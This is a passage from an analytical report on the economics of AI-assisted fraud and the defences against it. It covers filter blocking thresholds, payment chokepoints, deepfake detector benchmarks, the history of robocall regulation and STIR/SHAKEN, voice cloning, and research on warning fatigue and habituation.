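A fraudster pursues a target when p × G > C, that is, when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. If defences block a share b of attempts, and p is the chance of success for those that get through, the attack pays only if

(1 − b) × p × G > C

Rearranging this gives the break-even blocking rate, the value of b at which the attack stops paying:

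b* = 1 − C/(pG)

If p is 1% and G is $2,000, the result depends on cost as follows:

| Cost per attempt | Money back per dollar spent, with no filter | Break-even blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | 50% |
| $1 | $20 | 95% |
| $0.10 | $200 | 99.5% |
| $0.01 | $2,000 | 99.95% |

The formula has the same form as the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, with pG/C in place of R0. A fraud loses money when each dollar spent on it brings back less than a dollar, just as an epidemic shrinks when each case causes less than one new case on average. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each one that gets through brings in $20 on average, a fraudster who pays ten cents per attempt still doubles the money.

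In the Virus Bulletin test, the eight best products caught 99.84–99.99% of the emails that linked to phishing or malware sites. Those rates would make the ten-cent attack unprofitable, but if each attempt cost one cent, three of the eight products would catch too few. Filters also need to catch more when the messages are better. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that tailoring emails with a language model almost tripled the click rate at minimal cost. If the chance of stealing money also tripled, the ten-cent attack would break even at a catch rate of 99.83% instead of 99.5%.

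This is a simplified illustration. A 1% success rate is high for mass email, and the formula leaves out fixed costs, the risk of prison and attackers who want something other than money. It also treats every attempt as equally likely to be blocked, but a message that gets past a filter once will probably do so again.

### Protection for people without a filter

If filters make an attack unprofitable, fraudsters have a reason to abandon it altogether, which also protects people who have no filter. Suppose a share f of people have filters and the fraudster can't tell who they are. The average blocking rate is then f × b, and the attack stops paying when

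f × b ≥ 1 − C/(pG)

If a filter blocks 99.9% of attempts, an attack that costs $10 per attempt becomes unprofitable once about half the population has the filter. The other half is then protected too, much as herd immunity protects unvaccinated people. If each attempt costs ten cents, 99.6% of people need the filter before the rest are protected. Cheaper attacks therefore remove most of the protection that people with filters give to everyone else.

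Filters can make things worse for people without them if fraudsters know whom to avoid. Suppose a gang can make 1,000 calls a day to a town where half the people block them. If the gang learns to call only the other half, those people get 1,000 calls a day instead of 500. Such diversion is most likely when fraudsters can make only a limited number of attempts, as when humans make the calls. A mass email campaign that already reaches everyone has no spare attempts to redirect, although its senders might switch to text messages. It is uncertain which effect is larger in practice.

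### Cutting off the money

Defenders can also block the payment. If they stop a share b of messages and a share q of the payments that follow, the attack becomes unprofitable when

(1 − b) × (1 − q) ≤ C/(pG)

For the ten-cent attack, the right side is 0.5%. A filter that stops 95% of messages and a bank that stops 90% of payments would be just enough together if they fail independently, but neither would be nearly enough alone.

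Payments turned out to be the easiest place to intervene in the spam business. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They traced the sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. All 76 purchases with payment data went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. That figure is weighted by spam volume, so the share of actual sales could differ.

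Spammers could easily replace almost everything else. A domain name cost less than $1 in bulk, and hosting could cost as little as $30 a month. But Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find anyone who would provide a new card-processing account in less than five days, and few banks wanted such customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, only one new bank appeared. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved. They saw "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community", because investigators could update this blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than spammers could find new banks.

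Brand owners later used a version of this approach. As McCoy (2016) describes it, an investigator buys something from a counterfeit shop, identifies the account that receives the money and complains to Visa or MasterCard. Many sellers of pirated software lost their card processing this way in 2011 and 2012. But the sellers' payment processors responded by building systems to recognise and reject test purchases, and by sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

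The findings from 2010 may not apply to today's fraud. The sellers studied then had willing customers and needed to accept ordinary cards month after month. A fraudster who persuades a victim to send a bank transfer may need an account for only a few hours, and one who asks for cryptocurrency may not need a bank at all.

Delaying a bank transfer can help because it gives the victim time to reconsider before the fraudster gets the money. Suppose banks hold first payments to new recipients for a day, and half the victims cancel in that time. This halves the fraudster's expected gain, so the $10 attack only breaks even, even without a filter. But for the ten-cent attack to only break even, a filter would still have to block 99% of attempts, down from 99.5% without the delay. A delay would do little against long investment frauds, because the victim will still trust the adviser a day later. It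 could work against some cryptocurrency fraud if the bank delays the transfer that pays for the cryptocurrency.

### Attackers who test their messages

Because filters tend to repeat the same mistakes, the average blocking rate can be misleading. A filter that stops 99.9% of spam might block 999 campaigns entirely and let all of another through. The sender of that campaign earns as much as if there were no filter, at least until someone updates the filter.

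Attackers therefore have good reason to look for the message that gets through. Barracuda reports that they appear to use AI to test different wordings, partly to see which ones get past defences. But spammers were adapting to filters long before language models. In 2010, they were already advertising new throwaway domains whenever blacklists had made the old ones useless. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author of the academic study behind Barracuda's figures as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than to change their strategies. So AI may have sped up the search for gaps without otherwise changing it much.

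### Detecting AI-generated video

A filter for fake video has to recognise the output of generators that didn't exist when someone trained it. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested this with 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 fake ones from seven recent generators. They scored nine existing detectors by the chance that each would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares four of the nine with a newer detector, TwinD:

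| Detector | Older benchmark (CDFv3) | New generators (DF26) |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |
| TwinD | 90.4% | 95.8% |

The results in the first four rows look bad for automated detection. The detector DFD-FCG scored only 34.5% on the clips from commercial generators, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. People caught only 52.6% of the fakes, though this was better than guessing because they wrongly rejected just 24% of the real clips.

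The last row shows that detectors can catch up. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), whose research group also worked on DF26, trained a detector without any videos from the seven generators. Many generators produce the final pixels with a component called a decoder, which leaves faint traces. The researchers passed real video frames through one such decoder and trained TwinD to tell the results from the originals. This seems to work on generators that weren't used in training because their decoders leave similar traces. It could fail on a future generator that leaves different ones.

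Good benchmark results have also been a poor guide to how detectors perform outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a study of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. In that study, open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUROC, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) notes that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement on the fakes that matter.

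Even a detector that scores 95.8% could produce far too many false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, it would catch about 55% of fakes if its operator accepted false alarms on 1% of real videos. If one video in 1,000 is fake, it would flag about 18 real videos for every fake it caught. A platform could send the flagged videos to human reviewers, but it couldn't safely delete them all.

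Email filters avoid false alarms much better. Virus Bulletin, which tests them, subtracts five points from a product's score for each percentage point of false alarms. Coro narrowly missed an award in December 2025 because it had blocked four legitimate emails. In May, the eight best products each had no false alarms among 1,177 messages, but their true rates could still be as high as about 0.25%. At that rate, someone who receives 20 genuine emails a day would lose one about every 20 days, which might be worse than seeing an occasional spam email.

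### Provenance labels

Some cameras and AI tools attach a provenance label, a record of how they made a file, or hide a watermark in the image. This avoids having to guess a file's origin from its pixels, but it covers only tools whose makers take part. Three of the seven generators in DF26 have open weights, so users can run them without adding a label. Shykula and colleagues also used clips from four commercial generators, none of which had a visible watermark. Those clips may have had hidden watermarks, but these help only if someone checks for them with the right software.

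Labels on genuine material are useful when a source labels everything it publishes. If a bank signed all its videos, customers' software could reject any unsigned video presented as the bank's. The same rule would fail for video in general if only 10% of genuine videos had labels, because it would reject the other 90%. As with the email sent through Jira, a valid label wouldn't prove that the content was true.

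### Whether defence gets cheaper too

AI can do some kinds of checking with very little computing time. TwinD takes about an hour to train on one high-end graphics processor, or three hours for the final version, which averages three runs. It then checks about 1,000 frames a second, or about 31 videos a second at up to 32 frames per video. Shykula and colleagues needed between three and 33 minutes on a newer processor to make one five-second clip with the open models. In the time it takes to make the quickest fake, TwinD could check more than 5,000 videos, not counting the work of finding the face in each frame.

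The comparison is less favourable for a defender who has to check everything. If fewer than about one video in 5,000 is fake, checking them all takes more computing than making the fakes did. A platform also has to pay people to review the false alarms, and a faster detector doesn't by itself reduce that cost.

Defenders can often reuse existing email defenses. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier classifier trained only on ordinary emails and traditional phishing. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 91% in a test with 333 phishing emails written by language models. Defenders can also use language models to prepare for new attacks. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used them to turn real emails into 23,100 variants for testing filters.

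Whether AI lowers defenders' costs as quickly as attackers' costs probably depends on who is defending. A large email provider can spread the cost of an update over millions of customers and use one customer's report to protect all the others. A small organisation that runs its own filter has to find time to maintain it while attacks get cheaper.

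## Robocalls and cloned voices: a harm that became chronic

A robocall is an automatically dialed phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. American regulators have been fighting unwanted robocalls for more than two decades, since long before voice cloning was cheap. Like AI-assisted fraud, robocalls are a redeployed harm, because each call costs very little and the caller can always place another. There are also monthly estimates of how many robocalls people receive, which is rare for a harm of this kind. Robocalls are therefore a hard test of whether sustained effort can give society something like immunity.

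### Why mass calling became nearly free

A traditional phone line carries one call at a time, and calls from abroad used to be expensive. Internet telephony turns a call into data, so one computer can place many calls at once from almost anywhere. Callers can also display a false number on the recipient's screen, which is known as spoofing. Some spoofing is harmless. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but displays the office number. Scammers use spoofing to pose as a neighbour, a bank or a government agency. Blocking a number also does little good if the next call shows a different one.

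In July 2026, a single campaign offering "pre-approved" personal loans made more than 40 million calls from thousands of numbers, according to the consumer news site ConsumerAffairs. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per call, the calls for a fraudulent campaign of that size would cost $40,000. People who reported losing money to phone scams in the first half of 2026 lost $3,973 on average, so about ten victims would cover that cost, or one for every four million calls. If phone companies blocked 99% of the calls, the campaign would need ten victims from the 400,000 that got through, which still doesn't sound hard. This estimate leaves out the wages of whoever takes over when a recipient presses a key to hear more, but AI could lower that cost too.

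### Laws that scammers ignore

Since 1991, American law has restricted recorded and automatically dialled calls to people who haven't agreed to receive them. In 2003 the government added the National Do Not Call Registry, which gives telemarketers 31 days to stop calling a person who joins. The registry works on companies that want to stay within the law, but scammers often ignore it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which banned faking caller ID with intent to defraud, has the same limitation.

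Fines have been a weak deterrent because the government rarely collects them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, can fine illegal callers but has to ask the Department of Justice to take them to court for the money. The FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. In 2024, the department recovered $9.9 million from a man in Idaho. But in another case, a company that had helped callers place billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty and didn't have to pay it because it couldn't afford to.

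Many of the callers are also out of regulators' reach. In Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes call centres in countries where people "don't bat an eye" at the risk of FTC civil enforcement.

The rules for legal callers can also become looser. An FCC rule would have required telemarketers to get a person's consent separately for each seller, instead of letting one web form cover a long list of companies. A federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025, days before it would have taken effect. In September 2026 the FCC narrowed another rule, so that someone who opts out of one kind of informational message may keep receiving others from the same company (National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026)). This change is defensible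 because a person who tires of payment reminders may still want fraud alerts.

### How phone companies sign calls

The TRACED Act of December 2019 raised the penalties for illegal robocalls and, more importantly, gave phone companies more responsibility for the calls they carry. It led the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN, a system meant to show whether the number on the recipient's screen is genuine.

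When someone makes a call, their phone company attaches a digital signature, a code that other companies can check but can't easily forge. The signature includes one of three levels of attestation, which is the company's statement of how much it knows about the caller:

- Full attestation means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- Partial attestation means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
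- Gateway attestation means that the call came from outside its network, often from abroad, and it can't vouch for the caller.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the level, along with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, label it "spam likely" or block it. Large companies had to sign calls from June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023.

Signatures work only on networks that use internet technology, and many small phone companies still have older equipment. The Congressional Research Service says about 45% of call traffic has full attestation. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) says that in 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers had a signature, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. TNS sells call-protection services to phone companies, so it benefits if they see this gap as a problem. But even if most carriers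 are careful, a scammer needs only one that will take the calls.

Scam calls can also carry valid signatures. A signature concerns the right to use a number, so a scammer who rents a real number may get full attestation. TNS describes another method, the SIM box, which feeds calls into a mobile network so that they appear to start there. The carrier then gives them full attestation. Like the spam email sent through Jira, these calls pass because the check doesn't assess the caller's intentions.

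STIR/SHAKEN also does not cover text messages. The Congressional Research Service reports that spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls fell by about 11% from 2021 to 2022, which some credit to the system. But automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Some callers probably switched to texting because calls had become harder to get through, though texting might have grown anyway.

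### How many companies use it

U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has campaigned against robocalls for years, counts how many phone companies have fully installed the required technology:

| Count | Share fully installed |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | 17% |
| 2024 | 47% |
| September 2025 | 44% |
| 2026 | 42% |

The first figure comes from Public News Service (2021), the next two from CBS News and the last from ConsumerAffairs. In 2026, 4,853 of the 11,467 companies registered with the FCC had finished installing the technology. That is nearly ten times as many as in 2021, when 17% of about 3,000 providers was only around 500 companies. The falling share doesn't mean that companies are removing the technology, since the list has also grown and new companies may not have finished installing it.

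Counting companies understates how many calls the system covers, because it gives a tiny internet phone company the same weight as a national carrier. But even among the 34 largest or most significant companies, only 20 had installed the system across their whole networks five years after the first deadline. Ten had done part of the work and four had done none.

### Cutting off carriers

Phone companies are easier to hold accountable than callers, who can hide behind false numbers. Since 2021, companies have had to describe their anti-robocall measures in an FCC database. If the FCC removes a company from the database, other companies must refuse its calls, which effectively puts it out of business.

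An industry group traces suspicious calls backwards to find the companies responsible. It asks the recipient's phone company which company passed it the call, then asks that second company the same question, and continues until it reaches the source or a dead end. Each company has 24 hours to answer.

In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies that had appeared in these traces, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. State attorneys general also warned 37 companies. The Arizona Attorney General's Office reports that 13 of the 37 were then removed from the database, 19 stopped appearing in traces, and at least four closed the accounts of high-risk customers. The prosecutors are reporting on their own work, but the results suggest that carriers, unlike anonymous callers, respond to pressure.

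The August removals don't show whether the callers stopped or moved to other carriers. *FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) proposed rating phone companies and distinguished measures of what a company has done from measures of whether fewer illegal calls reach people. Removals and warnings are mostly evidence of the first kind. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), published the same year as the removals, reported that spam robocalls had reached a six-year high.

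Attorneys general told the FCC in September 2026 that certain phone companies let scam calls through because it is profitable, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026). A Senate bill would require each company to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls. The bond could make it more expensive for the owners of a banned company to start again under another name, though it would also burden small companies that have done nothing wrong.

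The FCC cut off eight more companies on 13 November 2026 for ignoring requests to trace robocalls (Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Six days later, it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, describes the vote as part of a campaign against robocalls and Chinese espionage. A company without direct access has to get numbers through another carrier, which could refuse. But the ban doesn't stop scammers who get numbers elsewhere or spoof them, so its effect on robocalls may be small.

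### What the monthly counts include

The most widely cited figures come from YouMail, which offers a call-blocking app and sells robocall protection to businesses and carriers. The company extrapolates from calls to its own users, as *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) explains. People who install such an app may get more robocalls than others, and YouMail benefits if the problem looks serious. The trend is probably more reliable than the totals, as long as the mix of users doesn't change much.

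YouMail estimates that Americans received 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. In the 12 months to June 2026 it was 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month total since 2022. Calls rose to 4.35 billion in July, the highest monthly total in a year.

These totals include school closures, prescription reminders and other calls that people may want. Separating the types changes the picture considerably. The table uses Digital IT News' *YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December* for 2025, works out 2024 from the yearly changes it gives, and takes July from ConsumerAffairs. All figures are in billions of calls a month:

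| Type of call | 2024 average | 2025 average | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Payment reminders | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Telemarketing and scams | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.13 |
| All robocalls | 4.40 | 4.38 | 4.1 | 4.35 |

Total calls were flat in 2025 because a fall in notifications and reminders offset a 15% rise in unwanted calls. The following July, total calls reached a one-year high, but unwanted calls were lower than in December. Notifications accounted for the whole increase since December, so a rise in scam calls was not the main reason for the high.

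TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026*, which uses YouMail's data, says that calls classed as scams rose by 14% in July and were 8% above a year earlier. Telemarketing must have fallen, since scam and telemarketing calls together grew by only 5.7%. The two are hard to tell apart, though. YouMail called one loan campaign in June illegal telemarketing "at best" and possibly a scam, so a change in how it classifies a few large campaigns could move hundreds of millions of calls from one category to the other.

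### Fewer calls, larger losses

PIRG's 2026 report, also based on YouMail's data, found that scam and unwanted calls fell from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026. But the average reported loss to a phone scam rose by nearly 8%, to the $3,973 used in the earlier example. The average reported loss to a scam text rose by about 35%, to $1,960 (ConsumerAffairs).

These averages come from people who reported losses to the FTC, and they don't show whether total losses rose. If the number of victims fell by the same proportion as unwanted calls, total losses to phone scams would have fallen by a little under 10%. If the number of victims stayed the same, total losses would have risen by 8%. An average can also rise because small scams have disappeared, which would be good news. The FTC's figure also covers all phone scams, including those in which a person dials the number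 and does the talking.

Still, the number of calls is a poor measure of the harm. A fraudster who uses stolen personal details to pose as someone's bank can make far fewer calls than a loan campaign and take more from each victim. PIRG's report cites such scams as one reason losses are growing.

### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's upcoming presidential primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls with spoofed numbers, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more carefully. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

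The FCC responded quickly to AI-generated voices. In February 2024 it declared that they count as "artificial" under the 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using them in robocalls. Recipients of illegal robocalls can sue for $500 to $1,500 per call. The ruling probably discourages companies with American offices and bank accounts, but it is less likely to deter scammers who were already breaking the law.

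The fake Biden call was also unusually easy to investigate. Thousands of people heard it, the news covered it immediately, and it went through an American carrier. A call to one grandmother in a cloned voice has none of these features. The Congressional Research Service says such a call wouldn't legally count as a robocall unless the scammer used an automatic dialler, which is unlikely when the target is a particular person. STIR/SHAKEN might stop the call if the number is false, but it can't detect a cloned voice.

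These calls would also be hard to see in YouMail's index, because the company identifies robocalls partly by recognising the same audio and calling patterns across many calls. YouMail's robocall count could therefore fall while fraud with cloned voices grew.

It is harder to establish whether voice-cloning fraud is growing. Listeners usually mistake a clone for the real speaker, so the technique clearly could work, and complaints that mention AI accounted for 4.3% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. But neither that figure nor the FTC's average separates cloned voices from other methods. The rise in phone losses could be due to more convincing voices, but it could equally be due to better use of stolen data or to scammers choosing richer targets. In a TNS survey, 77% of American adults were very concerned about AI being used to impersonate them, which is better evidence of worry than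 of losses.

### Slow success or a stable plateau?

One could read these two decades as slow success. The yearly total is at its lowest since 2022, the largest carriers sign most of the calls they exchange, and some smaller ones have stopped carrying suspicious traffic. A less hopeful reading is that unwanted calls have reached a plateau, and each countermeasure reduces them only until callers find a way around it. The Congressional Research Service describes such temporary reductions as common.

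The biggest recent decline in robocalls only partly supports the idea that enforcement reduces them. Robocalls peaked at about 5 billion in April 2025 and fell to just under 3.8 billion in October (YouMail, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025). More than half of that drop came before the mass removals in August, since July's total was already down to about 4.35 billion. The FCC's December 2024 threat to remove 2,411 companies might have scared some into behaving better, but calls then kept rising until April. Enforcement may have prolonged the decline, but it's hard to argue that it started the decline.

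It is also unclear whether calls rebounded after the pressure eased. PIRG counted 1,400 removals by October 2025, and the FCC's total was still only "more than 1,400" in November 2026, so removals had nearly stopped. Total calls rose by about 15% between October and July, but unwanted calls were lower in July than in December. At the end of 2025, YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, said that calls still exceeded 50 billion a year despite the efforts of government and industry, and he recommended apps like his own.

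So far, the number of unwanted calls fits the plateau better. Unwanted calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024, rose to 2.47 billion in 2025 and fell back to about 2.1 billion in 2026. Most of the improvement that PIRG reports only reversed the previous year's increase. In Britain, complaints about automated calls almost tripled between July and September 2026, to the highest level since 2021 (Information Commissioner's Office's *Complaints about automated nuisance calls hit five-year high*), though complaints can also rise because people become more willing to report calls.

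The countermeasures may still be working even though the number of robocalls has plateaued. Nobody knows how many there would be if phone companies didn't sign or block calls and accepted them from anyone. Cheap calls and better scripts give fraudsters reason to call more, so keeping the number level may take a lot of work. Similarly, active cyber defenders who are too few to eliminate a worm hold it at a lower level only while they keep working.

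On premise 3, callers haven't run short of people to call, since someone who hangs up today can be called on the same number tomorrow. The evidence on premise 4 is less one-sided, because the defences may be keeping the harm well below what it would otherwise be. Several years with unwanted calls well under 2 billion a month would be good evidence that the defences can do more than contain the harm, provided scam texts and losses didn't rise over the same period.

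## When people stop responding to a harm that continues

If phone companies and regulators stopped fighting robocalls, the calls would probably increase again. A harm that doesn't burn out can therefore outlast the response to it. This is a problem for premise 4, because even a defence that works is a poor substitute for immunity if people give it up while they still need it. But people also relax their defences for good reasons, and from the outside this can look the same as giving up too early.

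### Four reasons a response fades

Imagine a man whose bank shows him a fraud warning before every transfer. At first he reads each warning and phones the recipient to check. A year later he does neither. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Fatigue: he thinks the risk is as high as ever, but he is tired of making the calls.
- Habituation: he has seen the warning 200 times and no longer takes it in.
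- Normalization: he has come to regard losing some money to fraud as an acceptable cost of having a bank account.
- Reasonable adaptation: the bank now stops most fraudulent payments, so he has less to worry about.

Each explanation predicts that something different would make him careful again:

| | What has changed | What should bring the response back |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Willingness to make the effort | An easier precaution, or a rest |
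| Habituation | Attention to the signal | A warning that looks different or appears less often |
| Normalization | The standard of what is acceptable | A comparison with the old standard |
| Reasonable adaptation | The danger | Nothing, unless the protection fails |

To tell these explanations apart, the bank could first check whether customers who take no precautions lose less to fraud than such customers did a year ago. If they do, at least some of the drop in caution is reasonable. If they don't, the bank could randomly divide customers into three groups, then redesign the warning for one, make checking easier for another, and show the third how much fraud losses have grown. Whichever change makes people more careful points to a cause, although several causes can operate at once.

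People may also stop responding because they can't take the precaution or don't believe it works. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, distinguish these reasons from fatigue during COVID-19. Fatigue describes someone who gives up exhausted after weeks of following distancing rules, not someone who ignores the rules because they doubt that distancing helps.

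### The dispute over pandemic fatigue

According to Reicher and Drury's *Pandemic fatigue?* (2021), people in Britain cited public fatigue with COVID-19 precautions as a reason to delay restrictions in March and October 2020 and to loosen them at Christmas.

The broadest evidence that precautions declined comes from Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*. They analysed 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone-location data from 124. They compared people's behaviour with the first 30 days after their country's first restrictions, and adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point. The survey results, on a five-point scale, were:

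| Behaviour | Change after 150–180 days | Change after 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

The average for the two distancing behaviours had started at 4.24, so the drop was noticeable but moderate. The phone data also showed people going out more, then partly reversing that increase.

The difference between masks and distancing is consistent with fatigue, since staying at home is much harder than wearing a mask. Petherick and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they considered several other explanations. If people had stopped distancing because they couldn't afford it, the decline should have been steeper in poor countries, but it was steeper in rich ones. Changes in deaths and in public interest accounted for much of the later recovery but not for the decline. Weaker enforcement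 might have contributed, but there were no comparable data on it across countries.

Reicher and Drury objected that talk of fatigue misrepresented what people were doing. In Britain, more than 90% were still following the main rules, even though many were suffering for it. The great exception was self-isolation. Only about 18% of those who were supposed to isolate did so fully, but this seemed to be because they lacked money and space. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, though just as motivated. In New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms, food and even pet care, adherence reached 95%, though that figure rests partly on a personal communication. Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, also saw no downward trend that could be called fatigue in Britain by October 2020.

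The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reicher and Drury were describing how many people in one country still followed the rules, while Petherick and colleagues measured changes across many countries. Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2022), in *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines*, followed 50,851 British adults from April 2020 to February 2021 and found both sustained and declining compliance. About a third stayed highly compliant throughout. Just over half relaxed during the summer and returned to roughly their earlier level in the second wave. The remaining 15% became much less compliant and never fully recovered, though they still rated their compliance at about five out of seven. The sample wasn't random, and people who complied more were more likely to keep answering, so this last group may make up a larger share of the population.

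Wright and colleagues asked people whether they were following the recommendations, and a person can keep saying yes while doing less. *Adhering to COVID-19 health guidelines* describes two Israeli surveys five months apart that found no decline in reported precautions, although the government had eased many rules in between. One explanation it suggests is that people were taking fewer precautions but still felt they were complying. This kind of survey could miss normalization because the standards people judge themselves by change too. Questions about particular actions, such as how often someone went out, are less likely to miss it.

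Lilleholt and colleagues measured tiredness directly, with statements such as "I am losing my spirit to fight against COVID-19". In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, fatigue increased from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen again by September. More fatigued people reported taking fewer precautions. In an experiment with 1,584 participants, lowering people's motivation also lowered their intention to follow the recommendations, though people don't always do what they intend. So pandemic fatigue seems to have been real, but it didn't keep building up until people stopped taking precautions.

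Estimates of how much pandemic fatigue reduced compliance varied with the group studied. Franzen and Wöhner (2021), in *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a substantial drop in compliance between the first and second lockdowns among 400 young adults at a Swiss university. In a Dutch study of 20,475 people, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic. Adherence, however, was mostly stable from December 2020 to March 2022, so support for a rule can be a poor guide to whether people follow it.

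Some of the later relaxation was probably reasonable adaptation. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* reports that participants in Sweden took fewer precautions over time, but by the last survey, in December 2021, vaccination was widespread. Nguyen, Nguyen and Taylor-Robinson (2022), in *Global “flu-ization” of COVID-19*, attribute relaxed attitudes to a combination of weariness, vaccines and a milder variant. They also show how easily people can relax too soon. In early March 2022, Vietnam was about to declare COVID-19 endemic, and within days it had its largest recorded surge in cases.

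The contrast between masks and distancing suggests that people may keep up some defences against fraud. Hanging up and calling back on a known number takes a minute and is needed only when someone asks for money, so it should be easier to sustain than treating every message with suspicion.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

People start to tune out computer security warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure how people respond to repeated warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling after that.

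In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week to test whether rest restores people's attention to security warnings. Attention recovered partly overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. Brain scans don't show whether people obey a warning, so the researchers also ran a three-week experiment in which people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Over that time, people became substantially less likely to obey the warnings.

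Changing how the warning looked slowed the decline in both experiments. The altered warnings had a symbol, a red background or a small animation, but the task was the same. This is good evidence of habituation, since a new background colour doesn't make a precaution less tiring or a danger more serious. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that people heeded the altered warnings "20 percent more of the time". Three weeks is a short test, though, and people might eventually get used to the variations too.

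Harmless messages make the problem worse. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments showing that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, and argues that this can happen even when they can tell the two apart. A bank's fraud warning therefore competes for attention with every other message on the phone, including those from other banks, though making the warning look different from other messages helps.

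Ignoring warnings can also be sensible. If one warning in 1,000 is about a real threat and reading each one carefully takes ten seconds, catching one threat takes almost three hours. That is worthwhile if the threat would cost someone their savings, but not if it would cost them $5. In this case, sending fewer false alarms would help more than redesigning the warning, because it would make reading the warnings worth the time.

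### Unusual weather that becomes ordinary

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues ran something close to the first step of the bank's test in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019). They studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. Temperatures had changed by different amounts in different counties since the 1980s, so they could compare reactions to the same unusual weather where it was new and where it had become common.

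People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season, or unusually hot in hot, humid conditions. But after about five years of repeated cold spells, they no longer found the cold worth mentioning. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

People had stopped remarking on the weather, but they were no better protected from its effect on their mood. To see whether people had adapted, for example by buying better coats or air conditioners, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative their posts were, leaving out any that mentioned the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

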